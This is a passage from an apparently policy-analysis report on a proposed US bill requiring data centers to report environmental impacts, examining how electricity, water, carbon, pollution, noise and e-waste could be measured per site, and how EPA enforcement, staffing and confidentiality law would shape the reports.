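Supporters of the reporting bill can reply that limits need evidence. The officials who checked a site every two years under Markey's draft would need to know how much water it had used and what its generators had emitted, and they could get those figures from an annual report. In January, House Democrats Rob Menendez of New Jersey and Greg Casar of Texas combined the two approaches by introducing one bill to restrict data centers' energy use and another on transparency (Portuondo 2026, *Democrats target data centers’ energy, water use*). Food & Water Watch endorsed the Beyer and Barragán bill in June while campaigning for a moratorium, so it evidently does not see reports as a substitute for a ban.

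This reply works better for some controls than for others. A utility can charge a data center for a power line using its own meters and construction accounts, without EPA's help. A state that wants to cap water use in a dry summer, or a town that wants to set a noise limit, has much less data to work from. Reports would help most in those cases, as long as nobody waited for them before acting. Regulators could set a provisional limit from permits and engineering estimates, then adjust it when actual figures were available.

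### Construction and jobs

The Trump administration objects mainly to delay. Trump called the permitting law "one of the most monumental acts of economic legislation in American history". Jarrod Agen, who runs the White House's energy council, said the law would raise wages and release $1.5 trillion of energy investment "lingering in the bureaucracy of government", ABC News reports. On this view, every new condition delays construction work, local tax revenue and the power supply that AI companies need to compete with China.

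Agen's figures are forecasts for the whole energy industry from an official promoting the law, and they do not show how many jobs a particular condition would eliminate. The concern is still serious for a moratorium, which would stop construction immediately and could last indefinitely. It also applies to Markey's certificate, because a developer with no decision date may struggle to borrow money or reserve equipment. But the administration boasts that data centers must pay for their power, so it has already accepted one costly condition. The objection hardly applies to the reporting bill, which could not delay construction because an operator's first report would be due only after the data center was running.

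## Can the impacts be measured site by site?

A state that wants to cap a data center's water use needs figures for that data center, not for the whole company or region. Operators could read some of the quantities on the bill's list from meters they already have. They would have to model others, and experts have not agreed on what to count for a few items.

Suppose a data center has a capacity of 50 megawatts, uses 80 percent of it on average, and has a PUE of 1.2 and a WUE of 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour. In a year it uses 50 × 0.8 × 8,760 = 350,400 megawatt-hours.

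### Electricity, PUE and on-site power

Electricity is the easiest item to measure, because the utility has to meter it for billing. Calculating PUE requires one more reading, at the computing equipment. At the illustrative site, the computers use 292,000 megawatt-hours, and cooling and other overheads use the remaining 58,400.

The international standard for PUE, ISO/IEC 30134-2, lets operators measure the computing equipment's energy use at more than one point. If they measure it where power leaves the battery backup system, the losses between there and the servers count as computing, and the building looks slightly more efficient than it is. EPA could fix this by choosing one measurement point for all operators.

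The differences between sites are much larger than this error. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 for its data centers, compared with 1.54 in a 2025 global survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry research body. A site that used the same 292,000 megawatt-hours for computing would need about 318,000 in total at Google's PUE and 450,000 at the survey average.

A data center can have a good PUE even if its computers are doing nothing useful, since an idle server counts as computing equipment too. The bill's "performance per watt" is a better measure of useful work, but it needs a common test, because a chip maker's peak figure is a poor guide to how the chip performs at half load on a customer's tasks.

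On-site generation is almost as easy to report as grid power, because operators can put a meter on each generator. Backup generators are harder, since they run rarely and some owners keep poor fuel records. Alphabet, Google's parent company, estimates fuel use from a building's floor area when it lacks actual data, according to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* on the company's 2025 figures. It does the same for electricity when it has no bill or meter reading. These estimates may be acceptable in a global total, but a neighbor can learn almost nothing from them about one building.

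Leased sites also need a rule dividing reporting between landlord and tenant. Alphabet counts the electricity its own servers use in a rented data center as part of its operations, but puts the landlord's cooling and other overhead in a separate category for leased assets. If EPA let landlords and tenants each choose their own boundary, some of that overhead could be reported twice or not at all.

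### Water on site and at the power plant

Fully measuring a data center's water use requires one meter on the supply and another on the drain. Alphabet withdrew 14.7 billion gallons in 2025, discharged 3.8 billion and consumed the other 10.9 billion, or 74 percent. A town worried about whether its pipes are large enough needs the withdrawal figure. Consumption is usually more important if an aquifer is shrinking, though discharged water helps only if it returns to that aquifer.

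The illustrative site uses 292 million kilowatt-hours a year for computing. At 0.4 liters per kilowatt-hour, it would consume about 117 million liters of water a year, which is fairly low. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's 2024 average as 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, the same site would consume 336 million liters.

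WUE also has an international standard, ISO/IEC 30134-9, which a Washington State bill in Caltech's compilation would require operators to follow or match. California's AB 1577, according to Caltech's summary, instead defines WUE as a data center's total water consumption divided by the water its computing equipment uses. That is a ratio of two volumes rather than liters per kilowatt-hour, so the Washington and California figures would measure different things under the same name.

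Operators also need to report peak water use in hot weather separately. The illustrative site uses an average of 320,000 liters a day. If half of its yearly use fell in the 60 hottest days, it would need about 970,000 liters a day on those days, three times the average. Pennsylvania's AB 2777 would have operators report their highest daily use by month and water source. The meters used for the annual figure could also provide this data, so EPA would have little reason to leave it out.

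WUE omits the water that power plants use to make the site's electricity. Axios estimates that this indirect use is about 12 times direct use nationally. At that ratio, the illustrative site's indirect use would be 1.4 billion liters, or 4 liters per kilowatt-hour of electricity. But a ratio is a poor method for a single site because it would give a data center with no water cooling zero indirect use, even though the power plants that supply it still use water.

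A better method would multiply the site's electricity use by the average water use of the power plants in its region. It would also show the tradeoff between water used at the site and water used at power plants. Suppose the illustrative site switched to air cooling, which nearly eliminated its direct water use but raised its PUE to 1.3. It would need another 29,200 megawatt-hours of electricity. At 4 liters per kilowatt-hour, the power plants would use another 117 million liters, so the switch would save no water overall. It could still be a good choice if the site were in a desert and the power plants were next to a large river.

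California's AB 2619 would require data centers to report their direct, indirect and total water use. Operators can meter direct use, but indirect use will always be a modeled estimate because nobody can trace a site's electricity back to particular power plants.

### Two carbon figures for one site

The bill does not list total emissions as a separate item, but EPA would need an emissions figure to calculate carbon intensity per task. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of accounting rules, has two methods for calculating emissions from purchased electricity. The location-based method uses the average emissions of the local grid, while the market-based method uses the emissions of the power the company has contracted to buy.

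EPA's *Summary Data* (2025) lists average grid emissions of 741 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour in most of Texas and 438 pounds in most of California. Carbon dioxide equivalent converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The table applies these rates to the illustrative site's 350,400 megawatt-hours.

| Method | Assumption | Emissions (metric tons) |
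|---|---|---|
| Location-based | Texas grid average | 117,700 |
| Location-based | California grid average | 69,600 |
| Market-based, in Texas | Clean-power contracts cover three-quarters of the year's use | 29,400 |
| Market-based, in Texas | Clean-power contracts equal the whole year's use | 0 |

The same Texas site could therefore report 117,700 tons or zero with the same equipment. Both figures can be correct. The location-based figure reflects emissions from the grid that serves the site, while the market-based figure credits the company for the electricity and certificates it buys. The company deserves some credit if its contract leads to a new wind farm that would not otherwise exist. If it only buys certificates from a wind farm that was already running, its reported emissions fall but the grid's do not.

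Ernst & Young's review of Alphabet's figures lists 15.1 million metric tons of emissions for 2025 on the location-based method and 2.8 million on the market-based one. The location-based total is about 15 times the market-based total in North America, but only 1.2 times in Asia and the Pacific. Alphabet also reports that it got 100 percent of its electricity from renewable sources, but that percentage compares global totals over a whole year, so extra clean power in one region can make up for a shortage in another.

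The market-based method can also count the same wind farm twice. Once one company has claimed the farm's output, the power left for everyone else is dirtier than the grid average, and other companies should base their figures on this remaining power, called the residual mix. Alphabet says comprehensive rates are available only for Europe, but Green-e's *2024 Residual Mix Emissions Rates (2022 Data)* (2024) lists rates for American grids that exclude voluntary renewable purchases. The residual rate is 12 percent above the grid average in Texas but only 1 percent above it in California. In the table row where contracts cover three-quarters of the year's use, the Texas residual rate would raise emissions from 29,400 to about 33,000 tons.

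Grid averages are always somewhat out of date. EPA released the 2023 rates in January 2025 and planned to release the 2024 rates in January 2026, according to its *Detailed Data* (2025). Cornerstone, a data group outside EPA, has already used the 2024 rates in its *Emission Factors Hub 2026* (2026), which follows EPA's method. Reports would need to name the year of the rates they use, or a change in the grid could look like a change at the data center.

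### The dispute over hourly matching

The market-based rules are now under revision. A company can currently match its electricity use with clean power over a year, so surplus solar power from June can count toward electricity used on a December night. In October 2025 the body that maintains the Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed that large organizations match their use hour by hour, with power that could plausibly reach them.

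The change would greatly affect a data center that runs all night. Suppose the illustrative site's contracts equal its yearly use but are all for solar farms that produce power 10 hours a day. Under annual matching, its market-based emissions are zero. Under hourly matching, the contracts cover no more than 10 of every 24 hours, which leaves 204,400 megawatt-hours uncovered. At the average Texas emissions rate, that electricity would add about 68,700 tons.

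The proposal drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and most were unfavorable. According to Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, 22 percent of respondents, and 12 percent of responding businesses, strongly favored hourly matching. Opponents feared that it would discourage companies from buying clean power and create problems with data and audits. Supporters argued that claims should reflect when and where a company uses electricity.

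In July the standards board asked for more work on several market-based approaches instead of adopting the proposal, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). Argus Media expected a second consultation later in the year and a new standard in 2027 (*GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms*, 2026). The question was still open in October, when Worland described executives who turn guarded or go quiet when the subject comes up (*Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight*, 2026).

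Some companies already have hourly data. Google tracks its clean power with certificates for particular hours, according to a post on the company's blog, *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026). The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate goals, has made hourly matching optional for now, but it will require major energy users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation in each hour (Wright, 2026, *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*).

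EPA could ask for both the location-based and the market-based figure for each site without waiting for the new standard. The existing rules, which date from 2015, already require the location-based figure, and the market-based one wherever a company has contract information. If operators published only one, it should be the location-based figure, because readers could check it against the site's electricity use and EPA's grid rates. To check a market-based figure, they would need to see the contracts.

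### Carbon intensity per task

"Carbon intensity per task" is the hardest item on the list to define, because a task could be a one-line question or a day of programming. Google's study is still the most detailed published measurement of a commercial system. Elsworth and colleagues identified every model that serves the Gemini assistant, including the small ones that route and rank requests, and measured the power used by the machines running them. They added the power used by idle machines and data center overhead, then divided each model's total by the number of text prompts it had served.

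The researchers found that the median prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. They also tried a narrower method, similar to those in earlier studies, that counts only the energy used by AI chips in Google's most efficient data centers.

| Part of the system | Narrow method (watt-hours) | Full method (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | Not counted | 0.06 |
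| Idle machines | Not counted | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | Not counted | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The full method more than doubles the figure, and it still excludes training, the user's own device and the network outside the data center. Results also vary widely between independent tests. Elsworth and colleagues found a sixfold difference between two measurements of one open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters.

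The choice of a median matters just as much, because a median describes an ordinary request well but doesn't reflect the rare, long ones that use a lot of electricity. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), for example, cites an outside estimate of 33.8 watt-hours for a long prompt to GPT-5 with extended reasoning, about 140 times Google's median. If 99 of every 100 prompts used 0.24 watt-hours and one used 33.8, the median would be 0.24 but the average would be 0.58. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would then miss more than half of the electricity.

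A precise definition of "prompt" would help. Mytton points out in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google's paper lacks one. A per-prompt energy figure also goes out of date quickly. Google's energy use per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year, and Google warns that it will change again as models and users' behavior change.

Comparing companies is even harder. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for a 400-token reply from the French company's assistant (a token is a word or part of a word). Google's figure is 0.03 grams per prompt, but Google uses market-based emissions, while Mistral AI uses the location-based method. At Google's location-based rate for 2024, its prompt would come to about 0.09 grams, which reduces the gap between the companies from a factor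 of 38 to about 12.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the size of the models, the length of the replies and how each company counts the manufacture of its hardware. The water figures are even further apart, at 45 milliliters for Mistral AI and 0.26 milliliters for Google. Google counts only water used at its data centers, while Mistral AI's life-cycle study also covers stages such as making the servers. A ranking based on these numbers would reflect differences in accounting methods as much as differences between the assistants.

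When services share hardware, the operator also has to decide how much of the idle machines' energy to assign to each. Suppose a group of servers uses 100 kilowatt-hours in a day, including 20 while waiting for work. A chatbot accounts for 60 of the other 80 and a search tool for 20. If the operator divides the idle energy according to use, the search tool gets 5 kilowatt-hours of it, for a total of 25. If the operator reserves equal capacity for each service and divides the idle energy equally, the search tool gets 10, for a total of 30. Both methods are defensible, but the second makes the search tool's total a fifth higher.

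The unit does not work for training, because a site that only trains models answers no requests. An operator could spread the emissions from training over a model's later replies, but would first have to guess how many there will be. If training emits 20,000 metric tons, that adds 2 grams to each of 10 billion replies, or 0.2 grams to each of 100 billion.

Newer AI systems make "task" even harder to define. An AI agent plans, calls other software, checks its work and tries again, so one request can set off dozens of steps. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review from November, calls the energy use of such systems "largely unexplored". Researchers have started to measure it. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports energy per token and per task for AI agents that fix software problems.

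Energy per completed task is the better unit for agents, because a model that uses less energy per step can still use more in total if it keeps failing. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, give an example in which a small model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and a large one 99 percent. On a 20-step task, the small model succeeds 36 percent of the time and the large one 82 percent. If the small model uses a tenth of the energy per step, it uses less energy per success on 20-step tasks, but by 60 steps the large model uses less. Their tests of 15 open models showed the same pattern. On 100-step tasks, a model with 1.7 billion parameters used almost four times as much energy per success as one with 8 billion.

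To use this unit, EPA would need a fixed set of test tasks and a rule for what counts as success. Even then, the unit would mostly describe models rather than data centers. Google applies company-wide averages for emissions and water, so a prompt that runs in Texas gets the same figure as one that runs in Taiwan.

A simpler measure called carbon usage effectiveness avoids most of these problems by dividing a site's emissions by the electricity its computing equipment uses. For the illustrative site in Texas, 117,700 tons divided by 292,000 megawatt-hours is about 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The measure would not show whether the computing was efficient or worthwhile, but operators could report it for each site now.

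### Gas turbines and local air pollution

At EPA's average rate for Texas, generating the illustrative site's electricity would emit about 71 metric tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which help form smog. If the site burned gas in its own turbines instead, all of its nitrogen oxides would come from stacks near its neighbors, even if it had a contract for clean power elsewhere.

Regulators have measured the exhaust from turbines for decades. A large turbine can carry a continuous monitor in its stack. For smaller engines, operators usually test a few under load and multiply the results by hours of use or fuel burned. California's AB 1577 would require data on the fuel used by on-site generators, separated by type, which regulators could use to check the operator's estimate.

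Air permits can show which gas turbines a site has, but they miss any that run without a permit, as xAI's did in Memphis. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, counted 35 in aerial photographs in the spring of 2025. The permit the county health department issued that July covered 15.

A permit of this kind lists the approved equipment and the most it may emit in a year, so residents can learn quite a lot from it without a new federal law. But it does not list turbines that the operator never applied for. A yearly report might also be incomplete, since an operator that ignored the permit rules could leave equipment out of its report too. EPA could check reports against gas bills and aerial photographs, though it would need staff to do so.

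The bill's phrase "local air and water pollution" also leaves open whether operators must report their emissions or residents' exposure. A stack monitor measures what a turbine emits, but residents care about what they breathe, which also depends on the wind, the height of the stack and the traffic on nearby roads. To work out the data center's share, researchers need air monitors in the neighborhood and a model of how the exhaust spreads. Operators could report emissions right away, but it would be unreasonable to expect each of them to estimate its neighbors' exposure, and the separate estimates would be hard to compare.

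Water pollution is similar. A site that discharges into a river normally needs a permit and has to test the water. If a site instead sends its wastewater to a town's treatment plant, the town may be the only body that publishes results, and those results combine all its customers. An operator could still report the volume and temperature of the wastewater it sends and the treatment chemicals in it.

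### Noise and light

Anyone can measure noise with a calibrated sound meter, but deciding where, when and how to measure it is difficult. Data centers produce a steady hum from fans and cooling equipment, and much louder noise when backup generators run. Most noise limits use a scale that gives less weight to low-pitched sound, so a site can meet the limit while its hum still keeps people awake.

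Averages can also mislead. Suppose the noise at a property line is 45 decibels for 23 hours a day and 70 decibels for one hour while the operator tests generators. Because the decibel scale is logarithmic, the daily average is between 56 and 57 decibels, a level the neighbors never hear. A useful report would give the normal night level, the loudest hour and the number of hours the generators ran.

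The meter also picks up noise from highways, aircraft and factories. An operator can estimate its share by measuring before the site opens, but sites that are already open may have no earlier measurements. It can also shut equipment down for a short test, though few operators of busy data centers would want to do that. The site's light is easier to separate from other sources because the operator can switch off the outdoor lamps for a few minutes and measure the difference at the fence.

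EPA would be starting almost from scratch on noise, since it closed its noise control office in the early 1980s and left most of the work to states and towns. It could borrow a local procedure for the first reports, which would probably be good enough for a handful of readings at each site's boundary.

### Electronic waste over the hardware's life

An operator that owns its servers knows how many it removes each year. At 1.5 kilowatts per AI chip, the illustrative site has about 22,000 chips and would replace roughly 4,400 a year if each lasted five years. The operator could use its inventory to report the number, weight and destination of the equipment it removes.

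A data center operator is much less likely to know what happens to its servers after they leave the site. A buyer may run used chips for several more years, and a recycler may recover the metals or ship the equipment to another company. Someone also has to decide whether a resold server counts as waste when it leaves the first data center or only when its last owner throws it away. If servers move between sites, their waste could appear only in the last site's report.

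Company reports offer little help. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says the company kept 88 percent of its data centers' operational waste out of disposal in 2025. That figure covers all of its own data centers worldwide and does not separate servers from other waste. The rate could also stay at 88 percent while Google's total waste doubled, which would double the amount going to disposal.

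The bill makes the item harder to measure by asking for waste over "the full lifecycle" of hardware and models, which could include waste from chip factories. Operators would depend on their suppliers for this information, which the suppliers may not have. Only about 7 percent of Alphabet's reported emissions from equipment, buildings and other capital goods are based on data from its suppliers. The rest are based on models, average values and spending. Mistral AI had to approximate the impact of making its AI chips because no reliable life-cycle inventory for them existed.

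### What operators could report first

The table separates what operators could report with existing instruments and records from what needs an agreed method. The bill gives the NIST consortium the job of developing such methods.

| Subject | Possible in the first reports | Better left for the NIST consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity use, capacity, on-site and backup power, PUE, reused heat | Performance per watt |
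| Water | Withdrawal, consumption, source and highest daily use | Water used at power plants |
| Carbon | Location-based and market-based emissions for each site | Carbon intensity per task |
| Air and water pollution | Emissions from stacks, generator fuel, wastewater | The site's share of what neighbors breathe or drink |
| Noise and light | Readings at the property line, once EPA chooses a procedure | The site's share where other sources are close |
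| Electronic waste | Number, weight and destination of discarded equipment | Waste from chip factories and after resale |

The items in the first column would cover most of what a town is likely to ask about an operating site. The sponsors risk delay, however, because the bill requires EPA to write guidelines for every item on its list and to consult a consortium that has no deadline. A dispute over the size of a task could then delay a water figure that any operator can read off a meter. EPA could publish interim methods for the hard items and improve them later. Congress could prevent this delay more reliably by setting an early deadline for the metered items alone.

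## Would full reports be filed and published?

An operator that meters all its water and energy use could still send EPA a report with little detail, and it would probably not be fined under the bill. The bill's only fine is for a report that is six months overdue, and EPA could choose not to impose it.

EPA already runs a much stricter system, the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, which requires about 8,200 large emitters to report their emissions every year, according to Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (2026). According to FindLaw's *What are the compliance and enforcement provisions of this part?*, violations include failing to report, collect the necessary data, keep records or calculate emissions by the required method, and each day of a violation counts separately.

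| What the company does | Beyer and Barragán bill | Greenhouse gas program |
|---|---|---|
| Files nothing for seven months | EPA may impose a fine | Violation from the first day |
| Files five months late | EPA must seek a correction | Violation from the first day |
| Files on time but leaves out a required figure | EPA must seek a correction | Violation until the company supplies it |
| Files on time but uses the wrong method | EPA must seek a correction | Violation until the company fixes it |

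The Clean Air Act, as published by the research group TRAC, allows a penalty of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised the limit above $100,000. Even at the original rate, omitting a figure for 100 days could cost a company $2.5 million. The same $25,000 starting figure applies to violations of the Toxics Release Inventory, EPA's public register of toxic chemical releases, according to CustomsMobile's *Compliance and enforcement*. EPA usually settles for far less than the maximum, but a company that ignores a request for corrections still risks these penalties.

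The bill is also unclear about whether a company could be fined for reporting on only nine of its ten sites. The fine applies if "no reports" arrive, and this company has sent one. Yet EPA would base the amount on the size of the facilities "for which reports have not been submitted", which suggests that the sponsors wanted to penalize the omission of even a single site. The company would argue that it owes no fine, and it might win. Congress could resolve this by allowing fines for incomplete and misleading reports, as Vindman's bill would.

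A separate federal law makes it a crime to lie to a government agency, so an executive who invented a water figure would risk prosecution. That law does little about careless estimates or blank entries. Most of the largest technology companies would probably file reasonably complete reports anyway, because they have compliance departments and a gap in a public report would attract attention. The weak penalty matters more for little-known private developers and for any company with one especially embarrassing site.

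### How EPA could check the figures

The bill would have EPA collect enough detail to verify each report but would not require it to do so. In the greenhouse gas program, companies certify their own figures and EPA then checks them. The reporting software flags likely errors before a company submits its report, and EPA (2017) describes thousands of checks before and after submission. If a figure still looks wrong, the company has to correct it or explain why it is right, according to EPA. EPA's *How are emissions data verified?* explains that the agency chose this approach over third-party verification and added on-site audits.

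Similar software would catch some errors in data center reports. It could reject a report that a 50-megawatt site used 500,000 megawatt-hours in a year, because the site could use at most 438,000. It could also reject a PUE below 1, since a building cannot use less energy than the computers inside it. But if a site used 400 million liters of water and reported 300 million, both numbers would look plausible. EPA would need the site's water bills to find the error, and the legislation gives it no new power to demand them or inspect the site. EPA could inspect turbines under its existing Clean Air Act powers, but those would not help it check a water meter.

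EPA should be able to manage the workload. About 300 sites would have to report at first, compared with 8,200 emitters in the greenhouse gas program, and EPA could reuse much of that program's software and experience. But the agency is trying to close most of the program, so it would have to reuse them before they are lost.

### What has happened to greenhouse gas reporting

Congress ordered the greenhouse gas program in a spending law for 2008, and EPA wrote the program's rules under section 114 of the Clean Air Act (EPA, 2025). On 16 September 2025, EPA proposed to permanently end reporting for 46 of the program's 47 categories of emitters and suppliers. It would keep the requirement for petroleum and natural gas systems because a 2022 law requires it to collect their reports, but they would not have to resume reporting until 2034, Utility Dive reports. Congress had separately postponed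 until 2034 a fee on methane emissions that relies on those reports.

EPA called the reports unnecessary and burdensome, and estimated that ending them would save businesses at least $303 million a year. That averages about $37,000 for each of the 8,200 emitters. The cost could matter to a small paper mill, but it would be negligible for a company spending several billion dollars on a data center.

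The agency has not made the repeal final. It has instead kept moving the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions.

| EPA action | Deadline for the 2025 reports |
|---|---|
| Existing rule | 31 March 2026 |
| Proposal of September 2025 | 10 June 2026 |
| Final rule of February 2026 | 30 October 2026 |
| Interim rule of October 2026 | 10 March 2027 |

In February EPA said the postponement would provide flexibility while it worked on the wider proposal (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*, 2026). In October it said another delay would let companies benefit from any changes it might still make (EPA, 2026). The new deadline is only three weeks before the normal date for reports on 2026. EPA had also postponed the previous year's reports, originally due on 31 March 2025 (EPA, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting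 Rule for 2024*, 2025).

The Beyer and Barragán bill would be harder to undo because it would create a permanent duty in its own law, which EPA cannot repeal. But the treatment of oil and gas reporting suggests that a clear order from Congress may do more to keep a program in existence than to keep it on schedule. An agency that can postpone reports with a fixed due date would have even more freedom to delay reports without one.

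Santarsiero found in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (2026) that many oil and gas firms publicly asked EPA to keep its greenhouse gas reporting program while lobbying to weaken the program's methane rules. One industry consultant had predicted that a new calculation method could raise some companies' reported methane emissions by four to ten times. Edward Maibach, who studies climate communication at George Mason University, told Santarsiero that oil and gas executives prefer "weak rules they already comply with" to no rules. Data center operators might similarly accept an annual report but lobby over the calculation rules, such as whether "water use" includes the water used at power plants.

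### EPA's staff, budget and priorities

EPA's workforce shrank by more than 4,000, or 24 percent, to 12,849 in the year after Trump returned to office, according to *EPA Staffing Hits 40-Year Low As Trump Targets Its Public Health Experts* (Lavelle and Aldhous, 2026). The Environmental Protection Network's *EPA Staffing Fact Sheet* gives a figure of 12,198 for September 2025, based on a staffing plan the agency sent to the White House. The two counts may include different groups of workers, but both show a loss of about a quarter.

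EPA's budget has held up better. Republicans joined Democrats in limiting the 2026 cut to about $300 million, or 3 percent, according to Inside Climate News' *EPA Hits 40-Year Lows in Staffing After Trump Targets Its Public Health*. For 2027 the White House asked for a 52 percent cut, to $4.2 billion. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Budget Would Be Cut in Half With Trump's 2027 Proposal* (2026) reports that the plan would also end the Atmospheric Protection Program. That program has paid for greenhouse gas reporting, so EPA could lose the staff best prepared to run a reporting system for data centers. Congress may again refuse most of the cut, but the reporting bill doesn't reserve any money to carry it out.

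EPA's leaders openly support data center construction. "We want more data centers built," Administrator Lee Zeldin said in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA’s Zeldin Says Agency will Help Hyperscalers Cut Red Tape* (2026). On 10 June, the day after Markey introduced the Senate bill, Zeldin ruled out nationwide environmental standards for data centers, according to Guillén's *EPA won't set nationwide standards for data centers* (2026). The agency has created a "Data Centers Team" and sped up safety reviews of new chemicals for the industry, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. It has also published a guide to Clean Air Act rules for developers, communities and Tribes. In an EPA announcement, Aaron Szabo, who runs the agency's air office, described the goal as helping Americans "successfully build data centers."

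None of this proves that EPA would ignore a new law, and a team that knows the industry could write good reporting rules. But EPA's recent record on public information is less encouraging. In September the agency was working on a plan that could make it harder for people to learn about proposed AI data centers and comment on them, according to PBS News' *EPA proposal could leave the public in the dark on data center plans* (2026). EPA still publishes air pollution data, but its latest release omits the part residents most need, the estimates of cancer risk (Mulkey, *EPA’s cancer-risk data has gone dark*, 2026).

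Even if Congress enacted the bill in 2027, an unwilling EPA could finish the one-year study and delay almost everything else. NIST, which answers to the same president, could hold up the reporting rules by convening its consortium late, and EPA could then spend another year or two on public comments. The finished rules could require only one national total for water and a short paragraph on noise. Operators might not file anything before Trump leaves office in January 2029.

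A willing EPA could use the same loose wording to require monthly water figures for every site. The bill gives the agency so much freedom that the reports would depend heavily on who won the 2028 presidential election.

### What a court could order

Federal courts can order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this power to specific actions that a law requires. A judge could therefore order EPA to finish the study, hold the regional hearings or issue the reporting rules, but could not take over running the program.

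The study would be the easiest requirement to enforce in court because it has a deadline. The reporting rules have none, so a court would have to decide whether a delay was too long, and judges often give agencies several years. In 2009 EPA agreed to consider a petition for tighter limits on lead in household dust and paint. It still had not proposed a rule in December 2017, when a federal appeals court ordered it to do so within 90 days. A similar delay on a law passed in 2027 would last until 2035.

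A court could also strike down rules that left out a subject on the bill's list, such as noise, because the list is mandatory. Since 2024, federal courts have interpreted unclear laws themselves instead of deferring to the agency's reading. Environmental groups could argue that "the full range of environmental impacts" must include total greenhouse gas emissions, and courts would defer less to EPA's disagreement than they once did.

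It would be almost impossible to force EPA to fine an operator. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should generally defer to an agency's decision not to enforce a law, and the word "may" in the bill's penalty clause makes fines explicitly optional. The law behind the Toxics Release Inventory lets residents sue a company that fails to file its form. The Beyer and Barragán bill has no such provision, so people living near a data center could sue EPA over missing rules but could not use the bill to sue the operator over a missing report.

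### What companies could keep secret

EPA would have to publish what it received, except for confidential commercial information under exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. The Supreme Court made that exemption much wider in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each grocery store took in from food stamps. Lower courts had ordered the department to release the figures because doing so was unlikely to cause the stores substantial competitive harm, the test most courts had used since the 1970s.

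The justices rejected that test by six votes to three. They held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given some assurance that it will do the same. They did not decide whether the government's assurance is always necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer, in partial dissent, would have kept a requirement of genuine harm to the owner's business.

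Applied to data centers, the test would probably give uneven results.

| Figure | Argument for secrecy | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly electricity use | It can show when a company trains models and how much spare capacity it has | Usually confidential |
| Number and type of chips | It shows how much computing power the company has | Usually confidential |
| Annual electricity use | Competitors could estimate computing capacity from it | Depends on the company; weak for Meta, which publishes it |
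| Annual water use | It says something about cooling but little about computing | Depends on the company; weak for Google, which publishes it |
| Noise at the property line | Almost none, since anyone can measure it | Public |

The bill does not ask for the first two figures, although EPA might need them to check a report. Electronic waste figures could reveal how many chips an operator has. If it discarded 4,400 chips in a year and usually kept them for five years, a competitor could infer that it had about 22,000. EPA could reduce this risk by publishing the weight of the waste instead of the number of chips discarded.

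The test for keeping electricity and water figures secret depends on how each owner treats its own information. A company that has published its water use for years has almost no claim to secrecy, while one that makes every town sign a nondisclosure agreement has built up evidence for its claim. The operators that supporters of the bill most want to expose would therefore have the best legal case for keeping their figures private.

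EPA could weaken these claims by announcing in its rules that it would publish particular figures. Companies would then have no assurance of privacy when they filed, and Justice Department guidance issued after the ruling treats such a notice as strong evidence against confidentiality. An agency friendly to the industry could instead promise to protect the same figures. EPA has long made these decisions in advance for whole categories of data. In a 2014 rule, for example, it decided which new items in the greenhouse gas program were confidential.

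Anyone who requested the withheld figures under the Freedom of Information Act would have another argument. A 2016 amendment lets agencies withhold information only if they reasonably expect its release to harm an interest that the exemption protects. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that, for exemption 4, this means harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. A company could more easily show such harm from the release of its hourly electricity use than from the release of last year's water bill. It could also sue to stop EPA from releasing a figure, and even a weak case could keep the figure off the website for a year or more.

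### Why air emissions are different

Much of this argument does not arise under the Clean Air Act. When EPA collects information under section 114, companies can keep trade secrets confidential, but not "emission data". EPA defines the term broadly to include the amount and type of pollution from a source and the information needed to work them out. A company could not withhold the amount of nitrogen oxides its gas turbines emit merely because it had always kept that figure private.

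This rule would not automatically apply to reports under the new bill, because the bill creates its own reporting duty and refers only to exemption 4. EPA could solve the problem for turbines and backup generators by collecting their emissions under both laws. It could not do the same for water use, which is unrelated to air pollution. Electricity from the grid is also a poor fit, because the emissions come from power plants elsewhere.

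The greenhouse gas program also has a way to check calculations that depend on sensitive figures. EPA's 2014 rule set up a separate electronic system for 23 parts of the program. A company enters its sensitive figures into EPA's software, which calculates the emissions and checks the result. The company keeps the figures in its own records. EPA could handle carbon intensity per task the same way. An operator would enter its emissions and number of tasks, and EPA would publish only the ratio, though it would still need to publish total emissions separately.

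### Google's water use in The Dalles

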